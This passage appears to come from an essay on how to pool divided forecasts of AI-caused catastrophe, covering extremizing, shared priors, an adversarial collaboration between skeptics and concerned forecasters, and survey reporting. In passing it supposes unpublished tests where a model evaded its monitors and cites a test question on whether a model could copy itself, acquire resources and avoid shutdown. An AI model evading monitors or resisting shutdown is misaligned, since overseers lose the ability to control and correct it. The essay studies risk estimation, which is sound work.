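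Synergy is still possible in principle. Suppose the shared evidence supports a 5% risk. An engineer at an AI company has seen unpublished tests in which a model evaded its monitors, and a virologist has independent reasons to think that defences against new pathogens are weak. Each estimates the risk at 10%. If their evidence is independent given the truth, multiplying their odds and dividing once by the shared odds gives 19%. If the shared evidence supported 20% instead, the same two estimates would mean that both had found reassuring evidence, and the pooled probability would be 4.7%.

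Pooling rules other than a plain average therefore need an agreed starting point, and there isn't one for AI catastrophe. For the ten invented answers, the choice of starting point can produce almost any result:

| Probability supported by shared evidence | Geometric pool extremized by 1.73 | Answers multiplied as if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | One in 63 billion |
| 20% | 3.6% | One in 240,000 |
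| 10% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 28% | Practically certain |
| 0.1% | 68% | Practically certain |

The last column is absurd at both ends because the ten people surely share most of their evidence. The middle column is also hard to defend. Extremizing from 50% makes sense only if people would have given even odds before considering anything specific to AI, and few would do that for an event that has never happened. Someone who thinks the shared evidence supports 1% should instead move the pool up, to 28%.

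There is no special reason to use the factor of 1.73 here either, since its proof covers only estimates of quantities and its success on Metaculus came from questions that had resolved. If these ten people share nearly all their evidence, the right factor is close to 1 and the starting point matters much less. A factor of 1.1 would give 6.1% with a starting point of 50%, or 9.3% with a starting point of 1%. Without a track record or an agreed prior, leaving the pooled probability unchanged is more reasonable than extremizing it.

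### Two months of argument

Forecasters could in principle solve this problem by telling each other what they know. The Institute has tried this twice. In its tournament from June to October 2022, forecasters worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The AI experts and superforecasters still ended far apart on extinction, and neither group persuaded the other much.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly engaged with the arguments about AI, or that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all with tournament forecasts below 1% for extinction from AI. They also recruited eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers, whom they expected to give forecasts above 10%.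 Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side every two weeks. In the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Collapse meant a tiny economy or a population below one million for at least a million years.

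| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

In log-odds, the gap between the medians shrank by about 8%, and some of that movement did not come from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change both sides could read about in the news.

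The study also shows how little a single pooled number can convey about a divided group. The median of all 22 final forecasts was 2.2%, which is just the midpoint between the highest skeptic's forecast of 2% and the lowest concerned participant's forecast of 2.4%. The mean was 12.1%, about a hundred times the median skeptic's forecast.

### Why the forecasts stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the participants had understood each other, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They also asked whether the two sides expected different things in the near future. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid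 being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Differences in priors explain more of the disagreement. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The two groups chose different reference classes, and exchanging documents can't settle which is better.

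The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggests that this may come from the positions themselves rather than a general difference in outlook, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, whereas a skeptic can point to the past. Another reader replies that an argument that fails to move people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This reply would be more convincing if the forecasters had earned their records on similar questions, but in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question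 was open for only 214 days.

Weak incentives may also have contributed. Nobody can reward a forecast about 2100 when it resolves, and changing one's mind in front of allies can be hard. But incentives were no stronger on the question of whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, where the two groups' medians were 90% and 88%. Weak incentives alone would not explain why the groups agreed about powerful AI but disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred about what it would do.

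The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median date when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned participants. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, but when a question stops at 2100, it looks like a dispute about whether catastrophe will happen at all.

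The two groups stayed apart after sharing their evidence, so the gap probably comes mostly from priors and judgement rather than private evidence, although some of what they knew may have been hard to put into words. Averaging is therefore more appropriate than multiplication, but the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic average of the two final medians, 10%, suits a case where one group has the right view and nobody knows which. The geometric pool, 1.7%, is more suitable if both groups have misjudged the same evidence in opposite directions.

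The study also found that participants treat one another as sources of evidence. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people assume trusted peers would change their minds only because of important new information. This is sensible for an individual, but it means that one discovery could move many forecasts, some of them through other people's forecasts. Pooling the new forecasts as if they were independent would count that discovery many times.

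### Quoting a figure anyway

There are still good reasons to publish a pooled figure. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs some idea of its probability. Without a pooled figure, people can quote whichever individual estimate suits them. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article says that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, but calls the Institute's surveys the best attempt its writers know of. Market prices can't easily replace such surveys because, as an earlier section showed, a contract on extinction is worthless to a buyer who would have to survive to collect.

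Repeated surveys can also show changes in opinion if the question and the population stay the same, but a single average can still mislead. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51%.

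A rough figure may be enough for some decisions. Many of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The choice between 7.7% and 19.3% matters little to someone who thinks that way, but more to an official who has to weigh this risk against others or decide how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

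Track records may eventually help to choose weights. In 2022 the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so both predictions were too late, though the experts were closer. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. It will soon be clear which group was more accurate about capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much such results should affect trust in forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

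### What to publish with the average, or instead of it

The simplest thing to report alongside an average is the distribution of answers. In the combined AI Impacts answers, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These shares show that the mean of 18.2% is not a typical answer, and they don't depend on which average is used. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions about AI, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median alone leaves out both.

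When opinions form clusters, reporting each cluster separately is more informative than an average. Given figures of 0.12% and 20%, a reader can see how much the two groups disagree and decide how much to trust each. Someone who thinks the concerned group has a 10% chance of being right would arrive at about 2%, and someone who gives it an even chance would arrive at about 10%. But researchers chose those two groups because they disagreed. A survey of everyone might show opinions spread evenly between them, and then any boundary between clusters would be arbitrary.

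Researchers can also ask for verbal ratings instead of probabilities. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. Asked whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. This format avoids false precision, but two people who say "somewhat plausible" may mean very different probabilities, and a government can't weigh such answers against the cost of a policy.

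The reasons people give for their forecasts reveal the most about how much evidence they share. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading figures from AI companies and universities about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, including their reasoning and disagreements. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of written explanations from their panel. Explanations like these can show whether a hundred forecasts of 10% rest on one widely read argument or on several separate discoveries. However, staff at AI companies may not be free to describe unpublished results, so their explanations could leave out the evidence that other forecasters most need.
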